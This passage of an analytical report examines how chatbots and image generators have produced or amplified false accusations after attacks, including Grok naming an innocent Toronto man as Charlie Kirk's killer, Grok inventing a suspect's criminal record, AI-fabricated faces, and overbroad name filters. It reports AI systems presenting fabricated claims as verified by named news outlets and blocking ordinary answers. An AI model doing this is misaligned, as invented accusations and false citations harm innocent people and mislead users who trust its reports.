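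The filter reliably stopped ChatGPT from repeating the accusation, but it also blocked any other answer that named the person. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that asking about Zittrain or Turley ended the chat. Nobody could use ChatGPT to read about Hood's courage as a whistleblower or to summarise an article that quoted Turley. ChatGPT also couldn't discuss anyone else named David Mayer. OpenAI soon unblocked that name, but others remained blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, had not asked for a block and didn't know why his name was blocked.

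Willison notes that the filter was also limited to OpenAI's own ChatGPT apps. Products that other companies built on the same models through OpenAI's programming interface were not covered, so they could presumably still produce the false claims. A filter helps only people who have discovered an accusation and complained loudly enough. Techdirt calls filtering an easy but unsustainable way to avoid legal threats, and argues that responsibility should fall on users who publish an answer without checking it. Holding those users responsible would not have helped Hood with constituents who read the claim in ChatGPT themselves.

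Microsoft's fixed reply about Bernklau was more precise, because it corrected the claim and still allowed the chatbot to use his name. But someone has to write such a reply for every victim, and anyone who asks about Bernklau learns of the accusation along with the denial. Thorne thinks a permanent solution would mean removing Bernklau's name from his articles in the training text. That would also erase his work as a reporter.

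The Apertus models mostly refused to discuss private people's legal troubles. Such refusals protect even people who have never complained, but they also withhold true answers, for instance from a tenant checking a landlord's court record. Developers can limit this loss by letting a chatbot answer questions about crimes when it has found a reliable source. Requiring a source would have exposed the invented article about Turley if the software had checked that the link worked. In Bernklau's case, the chatbot would have found real court reports that he had written, so the software would also have to confirm that the page names the person as the offender. That check takes extra computing and depends on a model reading the page correctly.

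Training models to admit uncertainty comes closest to addressing the cause of fabrication, but it puts the first developer to try it at a disadvantage. On a test that doesn't penalise errors, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses correctly on a fifth of the rest scores 68%. If it admits ignorance instead of guessing, it scores 60% and drops down the rankings, although it makes no errors. With a penalty of one point per error, the guessing model would score only 36%. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring, and don't think that another specialised hallucination test would be enough. Models that admit uncertainty would also leave users without an answer more often.

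Admitting uncertainty also works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A model that is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time would answer under every rule in the table above, and under the strictest rule it would lose an average of three points per question. A byline repeated beside hundreds of crimes could produce this kind of overconfidence.

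## Wrong suspects named after attacks

In the first hours after a public attack, many people want to know who did it, and a chatbot that guesses can do a lot of damage because hardly anyone knows the answer yet. But people also invent suspects without AI, as they did in Britain in 2024 before riots broke out.

### Southport, July 2024

On 29 July 2024, a teenager stabbed three children to death and wounded others at a dance party in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on social media claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called Ali Al-Shakati. Police said the next day that this was not the suspect's name, according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

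An account on X (formerly Twitter) called Europe Invasion claimed that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant". The Independent reported that it was unclear where the account got this. A false name appeared later, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, traces it to Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news outlet. ISD's *From rumours to riots* says only that the site was among the first to publish the name, so someone else may have made it up. The site's article mixed the name with genuine police statements, and the name spread to Facebook, Telegram and YouTube after the site posted a link on X, according to Logically Facts (2024). Police arrested one X user on suspicion of knowingly spreading false information but did not charge them, for lack of evidence.

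Channel3Now may have used AI. The disinformation analyst Stephanie Lamy thought its mix of police statements and a false name suggested software that gathers text from news and social media, but she was inferring this from one article. Even if she is right, the software probably repeated a name that people had already posted.

A riot broke out in Southport on 30 July, the day police rejected the name. By the next evening, disorder had reached as far as Aldershot, in the south of England. Full Fact's *UK riots fact checked* (2024) records that a court allowed the media to name the real suspect, Axel Rudakubana, on 1 August. Rioting continued for several more days in many towns across England and in Northern Ireland.

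Estimates of how many people saw the false claims vary widely. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher, told the MPs that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. The Independent's *How lies and disinformation about Southport knife attack suspect led to riots* reports a lower count from Jones, at least 27 million, for posts stating or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, migrant, refugee or foreigner. The MPs also repeat a press estimate that people saw the false name 420,000 times, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. The 1.7 billion figure is the total number of followers of every account involved, so it counts the same people many times. The 420,000 figure is probably too low, since GNET recorded 1.4 million views for a single reply containing the name. Software also recommended the name to people who had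 not looked for it, through X's list of topics trending in the UK and TikTok's suggested searches.

Two committees of MPs examined the effects of the false claims. In *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), the Home Affairs Committee blamed official silence, which "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". The law protected the identity of a suspect under 18 and restricted the publication of anything that might prejudice a trial. Police and prosecutors discussed publishing the suspect's religious background because people were attacking Muslims, but they did not publish it.

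The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity, including the software that recommends posts, had "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". It based this on more than 80 written submissions and on testimony from campaigners, companies and regulators. Unlike the economists who studied Rwanda and Germany, no witness compared towns that the claims reached with towns they missed, so its conclusion is an informed judgement rather than a measured effect. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned the MPs against blaming the medium that carried the messages.

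Much of the evidence points to causes beyond the false name. Organisers planned the unrest in Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and some created accounts for the purpose with far-right symbols and calls for mass deportation. Patrick Hurley, the local MP, said that hundreds of people came to Southport from elsewhere to cause trouble. He thought some believed the rumours and others had helped to write them in bad faith. The riots also continued for several days after the name was shown to be false, which suggests it was not their main cause.

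Rioters could not attack Ali Al-Shakati because he did not exist. They attacked mosques and migrants instead, so their targets came from the rumour's claim that the suspect was a Muslim immigrant. The post making that claim had 6.8 million views by 8 August, almost five times as many as the same account's reply with the name. A reader who learned that the name was false could still believe the claim about religion and immigration.

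### Michael Mallinson and the killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, during an event at Utah Valley University. Police first detained George Zinn, an older man in glasses and a blue shirt who had claimed to be the killer. They soon ruled him out and charged him with obstruction. By then pictures of his arrest had spread, and some people thought they recognised him.

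They named Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. PolitiFact, citing The New York Times, reported that the rumour may have started with an X account that impersonated a local Fox television station. Tyla (2025) identifies the account as "Fox Reno 11" and reports that it placed a picture of Zinn beside one of Mallinson. The two men had similar haircuts, and the picture of Mallinson came from an old Twitter account that he thought he had deleted.

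From the start, posts spreading the rumour falsely cited authoritative sources. One post, with more than 992,000 views, attributed the claim to Fox News and described Mallinson as a member of the Utah Democratic Party. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, examined another post from the day of the shooting, which said the authorities had confirmed the killer's name, although they had not released one.

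Some users then asked Grok whether the rumour was true. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can question it publicly on X. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes its answer, which named Mallinson as the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of the three had reported this. The New York Times was about to publish an interview in which Mallinson said he had been in Toronto all along. Grok also described the picture of the other man as apparently showing Mallinson at the scene.

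People had invented the accusation, the party membership and the first false source before Grok replied. Grok added two more news organisations and the word "verified", which could make the claim easier to believe. It may also have spread the rumour further, because its replies on X are public and anyone can share them.

Mallinson was napping at about six that evening when his daughter rang and told him to delete his social media accounts, according to CBC News' *'I feel violated'*. Daily Hive's *Retired Canadian falsely identified as Charlie Kirk shooter* (2025) reported that thousands of posts carried his picture. People called him "pure evil" and a "liberal boomer lunatic", according to The Day's *Innocent man blamed for Kirk shooting*. In CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk*, Mallinson says he had never heard of Kirk before the killing. The coverage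 of his case describes abuse but no physical attack. The rumour wrongly placed him in Utah, which may have helped to protect him because anyone looking for him would have looked there.

A 29-year-old paralegal in Seattle seems to have fared worse, though no chatbot was involved. The Advocate reported that right-wing accounts spread her picture for two days as that of Kirk's killer. She thought the mistake arose because her profile picture came up in searches connected with another X user, who had posted about Kirk's event. Bank records, phone location data and a roommate could confirm that she had been at home. She still received threats full of slurs and contacted the FBI, according to TRT Balkan. Those accounts may have found her a more attractive target than a pensioner in Toronto because she is transgender.

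### Chatbots as fact-checkers

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities named Tyler Robinson, a 22-year-old from Utah, on 12 September. It did not say how it searched or how many posts it checked, so the count is a minimum and is not enough to work out how often Grok was wrong. Because the posts were public, even a few could have had many readers.

CBS News also found a dozen posts in which Grok said Kirk was alive the day after his death. Perplexity's account on X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario", and the company later removed the account. On the evening of 11 September, Google's AI Overview identified Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the man the FBI was looking for. Kozak's name appeared in many reports of the shooting, and the model gave him the wrong role in it, a mistake similar to Copilot's about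 Martin Bernklau. A human rumour preceded the accusation against Mallinson, but CBS News mentions none about Kozak, so the AI Overview may have produced the accusation by itself.

Google told CBS News that the vast majority of searches on the subject returned accurate answers. That may well be true, but a high average says little about this kind of question. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 names are circulating after an attack and one of them is right. A chatbot confirms the right name 90% of the time and each wrong name 30% of the time. On average it will confirm 0.9 right names and 5.7 wrong ones:

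P(name is right | chatbot confirms it) = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5.7) ≈ 14%

Even if the chatbot confirmed only 5% of the wrong names, about half the names it confirmed would still be wrong. If nobody has posted the right name yet, every name it confirms is wrong.

The sum also depends on the chatbot having evidence of its own. A chatbot that searches X for a name may find little except the posts that prompted the question. A hundred copies of a rumour can then look like a hundred separate reports, and a user who asks the chatbot for a second opinion gets the same rumour again. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people probably trust a machine more than a stranger online, because they don't think of it as partisan. If so, the chatbot's answer makes users more confident in the rumour without giving them any new evidence for it.

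A reporter can telephone the sheriff or the accused man. NewsGuard lists such calls among the checks that AI cannot do on its own, though this may change as AI agents learn to contact people. It also connects people's growing use of chatbots with technology companies' cuts to human fact-checking. In September 2025, The New York Times disproved the rumour by speaking to Mallinson, but Grok cited the newspaper as support for the rumour.

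The problem persisted a year later, at least with pictures. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported in September that Grok had repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, rejected the picture, and Copilot said it had insufficient evidence. The case involved no false accusation of a crime, but it shows that the failure depends on the product. Copilot's answer would also be right for most questions about an unnamed suspect.

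### Faces that a generator made up

On 11 September 2025 the FBI released stairwell camera pictures of a "person of interest" in the Kirk case. Several X users asked Grok to sharpen them, using it as an image generator.

The AI-altered images showed a different person, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. Grok replaced a flag and what looked like an eagle on the man's shirt with a white patch and random shapes, and changed the outline of his sunglasses. When a user asked it to improve the image quality, it produced a lookalike of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. In another altered picture, the man looked much older than Robinson. An X user with more than two million followers posted an AI-made video in which the man's features were smoothed and his shirt was jumbled, and people reposted it thousands of times.

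The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah then shared one of the pictures, with Grok's watermark visible, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later edited the post to say that AI appeared to have enhanced the image.

An AI-altered picture can cast doubt on a real suspect as well as direct suspicion at an innocent person. After the authorities published Robinson's mugshot, TikTok and X users compared it with an AI version of the FBI's picture, saw that the mouths and chins differed, and suggested that the police had the wrong man.

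An image generator cannot recover details that the camera did not record. If someone asks it to enlarge a blurred face from 20 by 20 pixels to 200 by 200, it has to produce 40,000 pixels from 400, so it supplies most of the detail itself. For example, a grey pixel with a brightness of 100 could stand for four smaller pixels of 100 each, or for two of 50 and two of 150. Both average 100, so the original cannot show which is right. The generator fills in whatever was common in similar pictures during its training.

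Krystyna Sikora of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, told PolitiFact that models repeat patterns and biases from their training material, and that poor training images lead to unrealistic results. Better training would remove the odd smoothness, but it would not supply the missing facts. A better generator would produce a more convincing face that was still largely a guess. (Software that combines several frames of real video can do more, because each frame may have recorded something new.)

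A mask is worse than blur because it hides the same part of the face in every frame. Suppose the visible eyes and forehead fit one adult in 10,000, or 25,000 people in a country with 250 million adults. Even if the generator always drew one of those 25,000 real faces, it would draw the right one only once in 25,000 attempts. If its picture resembled one adult in 100,000, about 2,500 innocent people would look like the man in it.

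### The two Steve Groves

On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Witness videos showed the agent with his face covered. According to the AI Incident Database, X users reportedly asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it produced a complete face.

The picture began to circulate late that evening with the name Steve Grove. NPR could not determine where the name came from (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). Nothing in the coverage suggests that Grok supplied it. Someone may have noticed a likeness to a real man, or attached a name at random. Grok made up the face and a person probably made up the accusation against a named man, which is roughly the reverse of what happened in the Mallinson case.

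By the next morning, at least two men were receiving angry messages. Steven Grove, who owns the gun shop Sigwo Arms in Springfield, Missouri, woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations, and faced threats online, according to Misbar (2026). Meta then shut down his Facebook account. He had spent the previous day at his shop or at home, and told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. He also said that he never goes by Steve and has about 20 inches of hair.

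PolitiFact noted that Grove resembled the unmasked man in the AI pictures. This was not evidence that he was the agent, because the invented face was not based on the agent's real one. An invented face will resemble somebody, and people on social media can search a whole country for a match. Grove's accusers may have taken the likeness as confirmation.

The other Steve Grove was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis. The Star Tribune said it was monitoring a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", but its statement gave no evidence of coordination. CrimeWatchMpls, a local crime account, told its more than 155,000 followers that Grove and the newspaper were complicit in the shooting. Neither man seems to have been physically attacked. The gun shop was probably easier to reach than the publisher, because the rumour led people to a business with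 a public address.

Journalists instead identified the agent from a public statement and a court filing. Vice-President JD Vance said that a car had dragged the agent in an earlier incident in June, and according to PolitiFact (2026), the details matched a federal court filing that named Jonathan Ross. The Star Tribune was among the outlets that identified him. This method could also have produced the wrong name, but readers could check each step. Nobody could check the lower half of the face in the AI picture, because the agent's mask had covered it.

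### A criminal record and a hero, both invented

Grok can also falsely attribute crimes to a suspect whom the police have correctly named. On 29 June 2025 a gunman killed two firefighters and injured a third in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho. The authorities found the suspected gunman, Wess Roley, aged 20, dead at the scene. The next day an X user posted screenshots in which Grok gave Roley a detailed criminal past, including an arrest in 2024 for attacking a woman with a knife, a guilty plea to a lesser assault charge, and an order to keep away from his family. One post repeating these claims had 1.8 million views.

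In *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley*, Tuquero (2025) found no support for any of Grok's details about him. The sheriff's office ran a national check and found no adult criminal record. Officers had dealt with Roley five times, over trespassing and concerns for his welfare. A court can seal a juvenile record, but Roley would have been an adult or close to it in 2024. Two offices in the Arizona county where he had once lived also found no cases.

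One detail may have come from divorce records from 2015, in which a court ordered Roley's father to stay away from Roley and his mother. Grok may have reversed the order, as ChatGPT reversed Brian Hood's role in the bribery case. The knife attack has no such explanation. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a language model inventing an accusation by itself and people only passing it on. Reports mention no harassment of the family, but a false record of violence could lead people to blame relatives or police for missing warnings that never existed.

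In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 44-year-old tobacco shop owner, seized a rifle from one of the gunmen and suffered gunshot wounds. Grok repeatedly gave the credit to "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who did not exist. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) traced Crabtree to a fake news website registered on the day of the attack, which included invented quotations from his hospital bed.

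People or their tools had planted this story, and Grok repeated it. The story praised an imaginary man, but whoever built the site could just as easily have named a suspect. Shortly after an attack, a chatbot's web search will find few reliable pages, and a page written to plant a false accusation may match the question better than any of them.

Grok also described a video of Ahmed tackling the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, and said a photograph of the injured Ahmed showed an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. Grok made these errors by misreading the images, and no one appears to have planted them.

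The false accusation after the Bondi attack came from people, not a language model. One of the alleged attackers shared the name Naveed Akram with a 30-year-old Pakistani man living in the same Australian state. Accounts based in India promoted the innocent man's photograph, and CBS News picked it up. He said his life had become a "nightmare". The Sydney Morning Herald does not report a physical attack on him. Someone also created a Google Maps entry that marked an alleged gunman's home address as a mosque. Until Google removed it, the entry gave anyone looking for revenge a location and a religious target.

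### How fast the corrections came

In most of these cases somebody with first-hand knowledge contradicted the false claim within about a day.

| Claim | When it was spreading | First known correction | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ali Al-Shakati" | 29 July 2024 | Police rejected the name on 30 July | Media named the suspect on 1 August |
| Roley's criminal record | 30 June 2025 | The sheriff reported no record the same day | PolitiFact rated the claim false on 1 July |
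| Mallinson as the killer | 10 September 2025 | Mallinson denied it to a reporter the same day | Authorities named Robinson on 12 September |
| Kozak as the person of interest | Late on 11 September 2025 | The claim had gone from Google's answer by morning | Authorities named Robinson on 12 September |
| "Steve Grove" | Late on 7 January 2026 | The Star Tribune issued a denial on 8 January | News outlets identified the agent |

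A one-day turnaround is quick for a newsroom but can be too slow to protect someone who is falsely accused. Strangers had found Steven Grove's Facebook pages before he woke up, and Mallinson's daughter rang him on the evening of the shooting. The riot in Southport began the same day police rejected the false name. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* reports that official information did little to slow the name's spread.

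Grok eventually posted that it had misidentified Kirk's killer, but by then the wrong name and face were circulating in other people's posts. CBS News does not report when Grok posted the correction. Someone who had seen only a screenshot of the earlier answer would not have received it. Google's claim about Kozak disappeared, which prevented further harm but left earlier readers uninformed. A company that keeps a record of who received a false accusation could send those users a correction, which would make the accusation easier to correct than a rumour on WhatsApp.

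Corrections from other users can be slow to appear. X relies on Community Notes, which users write and which appear under a post only if enough other users agree. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts during the Southport unrest and found notes on about one of them (0.1%). That figure is a slightly unfair measure of the system, because the group chose accounts it considered harmful and some of their posts were opinions about Islam that no fact-check could settle. But the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the MPs that most proposed notes never appear, because the system waits for consensus. X and Meta cite evidence that people share posts with notes 50–61% less, but many shares may already have happened before a note appears.

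Platforms can act faster when they don't have to wait for agreement. TikTok told the MPs that it removed the false Southport name from its suggested searches on the evening it appeared, and from its search results the next day. People could still post the name, but TikTok's software stopped recommending it. Shutting down Steven Grove's Facebook account was a much worse intervention, because it silenced a man who was trying to say he was innocent.

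Police can correct a false name with the most authority, but they are often the least free to speak. Merseyside Police could deny a false name, but nobody could publish the suspect's real name for two more days. In Minneapolis, the Department of Homeland Security refused to name the agent to protect him. Officials could deny a false name without giving the true one, which would have helped both Groves. This works less well as a general rule, because if officials deny every wrong name, people will take a refusal to comment as confirmation of the right one. Police can also be wrong, as the sheriff's office in Utah was when it shared Grok's picture.

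After an attack, it seems worthwhile for chatbots to name a culprit only when a reliable source has done so, even if that means naming no one for a few hours. This rule would have blocked Grok's answer about Mallinson and Google's about Kozak. It would not have protected Roley, whom the authorities had already named, unless the chatbot also required a reliable source for every further crime it attributed to Roley. The rule also would not address users who ask an image generator to show the face behind an agent's mask. The generator would have to refuse, or at least not present an invented face as the agent's.

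## Violence in 2026 after AI-made images

Two innocent men received angry messages because of the invented face from Minneapolis, but apparently neither was physically attacked. In August 2026, people in rural Romania attacked an ambulance crew after false stories, some with AI-made pictures, spread on TikTok. Seven weeks later, police in the Indian city of Ujjain blamed AI-made pictures and videos for a clash near a mosque.

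### The ambulance in Recea-Cristur

On Saturday 8 August, an ambulance crew went to Recea-Cristur, a commune (group of villages) in Cluj county, Romania, to take a patient to hospital. *TikTok, despre cazul „ambulanța neagră”* (Tătaru, 2026) reports that the medics stopped to ask residents for directions, and that the residents began filming and grew agitated. After the crew had collected the patient, a car blocked the ambulance and several people got out with bats and axes. *Raed Arafat condamnă atacul asupra ambulanței din Cluj* (Manea, 2026) reports that this happened after nine in the evening.

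The doctor on board said that the attackers struck the ambulance repeatedly with an axe and that only the driver's quick thinking had prevented deaths. Mares (2026), in *„Ambulanța neagră” revine și face victime*, reports that the driver turned the vehicle round and escaped. As he did so, an attacker threw a rock that broke the window, and the glass cut the driver's cornea. He drove on to the hospital and went straight into surgery. His recovery could take about three months.

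Police first detained three young people from the commune, aged 18, 22 and 24, Ionescu (2026) reported in *Primele măsuri luate după ce o ambulanță a fost atacată în Cluj*. By Monday a court had ordered 30 days' detention for a woman and six men, according to Ciobanu (2026) in *Șapte persoane, arestate după atacul cu topoare și pietre asupra unei ambulanțe*. DCNews' *Cele 7 persoane care au atacat ”ambulanța neagră” rămân în arest preventiv* (2026) reports that they lost their appeals against detention on 20 August. On 30 September, Pirv (2026) reported in *Ambulanță atacată cu bâte și pietre în județul Cluj* that eight people were to stand trial, accused of blocking and attacking an ambulance that was responding to a call. Pirv places the attack in Căprioara, one of the commune's villages.

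There were eight defendants, far fewer than the hundreds who gathered at Rainpada, although some reports described a furious crowd. A group of eight can form in minutes, without a livestream or church bells to summon it.

### The black ambulance

Romanians have long told stories about a "black ambulance" that steals children. Rob (2026) writes in *„Ambulanța neagră”, o dezinformare* that people now post these stories with photographs and videos they have made or edited with AI. The day after the attack, the Interior Ministry said that Romania had no recorded case of an ambulance being used in a kidnapping.

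The injured driver had already heard of the rumour. He told reporters that a clip going round on TikTok presented ambulances "of the kind we work with" as the black ambulance. That detail may have mattered more than how the clip was made, because it connected an old legend to a vehicle that might turn up in the village. The ambulance was also new, so residents may never have seen one like it. Actualitatea prahoveană's *Șapte persoane arestate preventiv pentru atacul asupra unei ambulanțe* quotes Romania's emergency department as saying that the health service had recently bought it under a national recovery plan.

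The best evidence that AI made any of the clips comes from the news site HotNews. Udrea (2026), in *Uite cât de simplu poți afla dacă un clip de pe TikTok*, points out that the ambulance in one viral clip has the number plate "B 666 AMB" at the front and a different one at the back. HotNews also published a picture of posts that the Interior Ministry had marked as false, with a caption saying that some contained AI-generated material. The mismatched plates are a good clue for a viewer who is already suspicious, but anyone who believes in the kidnappers could easily take them as a criminal's trick.

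The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the attack, *AI-Generated Misinformation Sparks Violent Attack on Ambulance Crew in Romania*, makes much stronger claims than HotNews did. According to the entry, AI-made and manipulated images fuelled the rumours, the misinformation "incited" the attack, and AI's role was "pivotal". The entry doesn't name anyone who examined the images or asked the attackers what they had seen. Its text is labelled as AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to report the information as the OECD's official view. The entry is best read as a machine's summary of press coverage that adds no evidence about the cause.

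The police, quoted in *„Condiția obligatorie” pentru a fi infracțiune răspândirea de informații false* (Ionescu, 2026), were more cautious and said that, according to preliminary information, false information and rumours online had influenced the attack. That covers real footage with a false caption as well as AI-generated images. Citing the local site Dejeanul, Tudor (2026) reports in *Ambulanță atacată cu topoarele la Cluj din cauza unui clip TikTok* that the attackers had seen TikTok clips about an ambulance that steals children, but does not say that AI made the clips. In Malaysia, Bernama's *Fake News on TikTok Leads Transylvanian Villagers To Attack Ambulance* (2026) carried a German news agency's report, which cited Romanian media. The many articles blaming TikTok therefore rest on far fewer original reports.

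The attackers may well have seen an AI-made clip, but that would prove little about whether AI-made clips caused the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the clips about the black ambulance were AI-made and that one attacker had watched five chosen at random. The chance that at least one was AI-made would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. But that person would also have watched about four other clips with the same story, and had probably heard the legend before. TikTok's recommendations are not random, so some viewers would have seen only AI-made clips and others none. Police could check the defendants' phones to find out which clips they had watched, but it would be harder to establish whether the clips made without AI would have been enough to provoke the attack.

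The clips illustrated a legend that viewers already knew, and even a crude picture can be convincing when the story is familiar. People who had never used TikTok could have heard about the black ambulance from neighbours. The emergency department said that the rumour comes back online periodically. Actualitatea prahoveană writes that "this time" the myth led to an attack, which implies that earlier revivals did not. If so, something had changed by 2026. AI-made pictures may explain the change, but so may TikTok's reach or the arrival of unfamiliar ambulances, and one attack is not enough evidence to choose between them.

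### Poverty, ignorance and official silence

A week after the attack, HotNews sent a reporter to the commune. The commune is not "a collapsed world", according to the headline of Ivanov's article, *Am fost în comuna din Cluj unde a fost atacată ambulanța* (2026). It has a school and a centre for elderly people that it renovated with European money, and a park with a socket for charging phones. The mayor met the families of the young people under arrest.

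Ivanov's report is evidence against the idea that the attack happened because the state had abandoned the place. It is weaker evidence about the attackers' lives, because a family can be poor in a village with a new school. It is also little evidence of how much residents knew, since a renovated building does not show what local adults learned as children, or whether anyone taught them to question a video. Ignorance is also a poor explanation because many people across Romania presumably saw the clips and knew no more about ambulances than the people of Recea-Cristur did, yet they did not attack anyone. The researchers who interviewed WhatsApp users in India had similar doubts about blaming rumours on poor and badly educated villagers.

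Valentin Jucan, the interim head of Romania's broadcasting regulator, instead blamed the state, whose communication he calls "almost non-existent". In Ungureanu's interview, *Cazul „ambulanței negre”* (2026), he says that disinformation often arises because the state does not communicate. British MPs made much the same argument about Southport, but there the law limited what police could say about a suspect. The Romanian authorities had no suspect to protect and knew that the legend kept returning, so they could have denied it as easily in July as on 9 August.

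An earlier denial might have made little difference to people who believed the legend, because its kidnappers drive an official vehicle, which gives believers a reason to distrust the ministry. A familiar local doctor or ambulance driver showing residents the new vehicle would probably have been more persuasive, for the same reason that known residents were safer messengers in India.

### What the authorities and TikTok did

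After the attack, police explained that spreading a false story is not always a crime in Romania. Ionescu reports that the law sets a "mandatory condition". Article 404 of the criminal code punishes knowingly spreading false information if this endangers national security. Someone who shared a clip of the black ambulance out of fear did not know it was false, and prosecutors might struggle to prove that even a deliberate hoaxer had endangered national security. The people who attacked with axes are much easier to prosecute than whoever made the clips.

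Oana Gheorghiu, the interim deputy prime minister, called for a law against disinformation (Mocanu, 2026, *Oana Gheorghiu, despre ambulanța atacată la Cluj*). The defence minister, Radu Miruță, had proposed one the year before that would oblige platforms to limit content that is illegal, incites hatred or manipulates the public on matters of national interest. Raluca Turcan, a member of parliament and former culture minister, asked for a ban on TikTok. A ban would have blocked the clips for people who obeyed it, but it would not have stopped people from telling the legend, which is older than TikTok.

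The regulator, the CNA, acted faster than parliament could. On 11 August it considered a monitoring report with 57 links that its staff had collected on their own initiative and 33 others, and decided to order action against the content. According to Antipa (2026), in *„Ambulanța Neagră”, virală pe rețelele sociale*, the CNA relied on an article of the audiovisual law that obliges media service providers to inform the public objectively by presenting facts correctly. This duty is reasonable for a television station, but it is odd to apply it to a private person with a phone.

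At the same meeting, the CNA applied the article to a Facebook post that accused the politician Ilie Bolojan of sending power to Moldova every evening while Romanians had to save it. A false claim about energy policy is much less dangerous than a false claim that ambulance crews steal children, and a rule that treats both alike could also apply to ordinary political argument. Limiting emergency orders to posts that might provoke an attack on identifiable people would have covered the ambulance clips with less risk to free speech.

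TikTok told Tătaru that it was monitoring the situation and working with the authorities. It said that in the first quarter of 2026 it had removed 99.6% of the videos that broke its misinformation rules before anyone reported them. This figure can only include videos that TikTok knew about. If TikTok found 1,000 videos and removed 996 of them before anyone reported them, the rate would be 99.6% even if another 9,000 remained online unnoticed. The regulator's 90 links are better evidence of what was still available after the attack, though some of the videos may not have broken TikTok's rules.

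A month before the attack, TikTok had announced better AI detection to combat accounts that publish only AI-made videos, Dumitru (2026) reported in *TikTok ia măsuri împotriva conturilor care publică exclusiv conținut generat de IA*. That description would not cover an account that mixed real and AI-made clips, or footage of a real ambulance with a caption calling it a kidnapper's van, which could have frightened people just as much.

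### The mosque in Ujjain

Ujjain, in the state of Madhya Pradesh, is preparing for Simhastha, a Hindu pilgrimage festival, in 2028. The authorities want to widen a road to the city's temples, and part of the Shahi Masjid, a mosque at least a century old, is in the way. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the district administration put the affected part at about nine feet by four. In September the state's high court allowed the demolition of that part, and protests began on Saturday 26 September.

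The protesters had a real grievance. The state planned to demolish part of a place of worship to make room for another religion's festival, and even a small part can matter a great deal to the people who pray there. Many Indian Muslims also remember the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd destroyed in 1992. Some protesters may have doubted that the demolition would stop where officials said it would.

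Police blamed the trouble on people who misrepresented a limited, agreed plan to remove part of the mosque. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that, according to police, posts with AI-made pictures and videos falsely claimed that the authorities would demolish the whole mosque. Some posts compared the plan to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, and others asked people to come and stop it. On Sunday night, the mosque committee and religious leaders reportedly agreed to remove the required part themselves. The protesters then went home and the administration withdrew its earthmovers, according to The New Indian Express's *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026).

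The agreement lasted only a few hours. On Monday morning a group of women blocked a road about five kilometres from the city centre, and men gathered about 100 metres from the mosque. When police tried to disperse the men, several groups, mostly of young people, allegedly threw stones from the narrow lanes. Police used tear gas and, according to Jagran, charged with canes. Mehta reports that six police officers were injured. Mehta writes that the clash broke out during the demolition, whereas The New Indian Express describes the removal as still a proposal that morning. The difference matters because the sight of workers breaking the wall would have been enough to anger people without any picture.

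Later that day, women gathered at the mosque to demand an end to the demolition. By evening the police had opened a case against ten people over the stone-throwing and disorder, and said five of them were social media influencers who had spread misinformation. The police also registered a case over the online posts for offences, including promoting enmity between religious groups, that apply whether a picture is AI-made or genuine.

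Police said one Instagram post calling on people to gather was dated 27 September, a day after the protests began, so it could have enlarged them but not started them. False claims that the whole mosque would be lost might explain why some people returned after their leaders had made a deal, but they may simply have rejected the deal, since it still meant losing part of the mosque. The police had an interest in blaming misinformation, because the alternative explanations concerned the authorities' own plan and officers' handling of the crowd. Even so, they said they were still investigating what part the messages had played.

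An appeal to stop a demolition is also different from a false accusation. A post would not be fabricated if it correctly said that part of the mosque was to be demolished and asked people to protest. A picture of the whole building in ruins would be deceptive if viewers took it for a real plan, but some might see it as an expression of fear. The legal case should depend on what each person posted, not only on whether they used AI.

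### What image generators added

In both places, the AI-made images drew on material that people had already supplied. The Romanian accusation that ambulances were stealing children was entirely false, so the authorities could deny all of it, and if people had believed them, the accusation would have had no basis left. Officials in Ujjain could deny that they would take the entire mosque, but they did plan to take part of it, and that dispute would have remained even if every AI-made picture had been removed.

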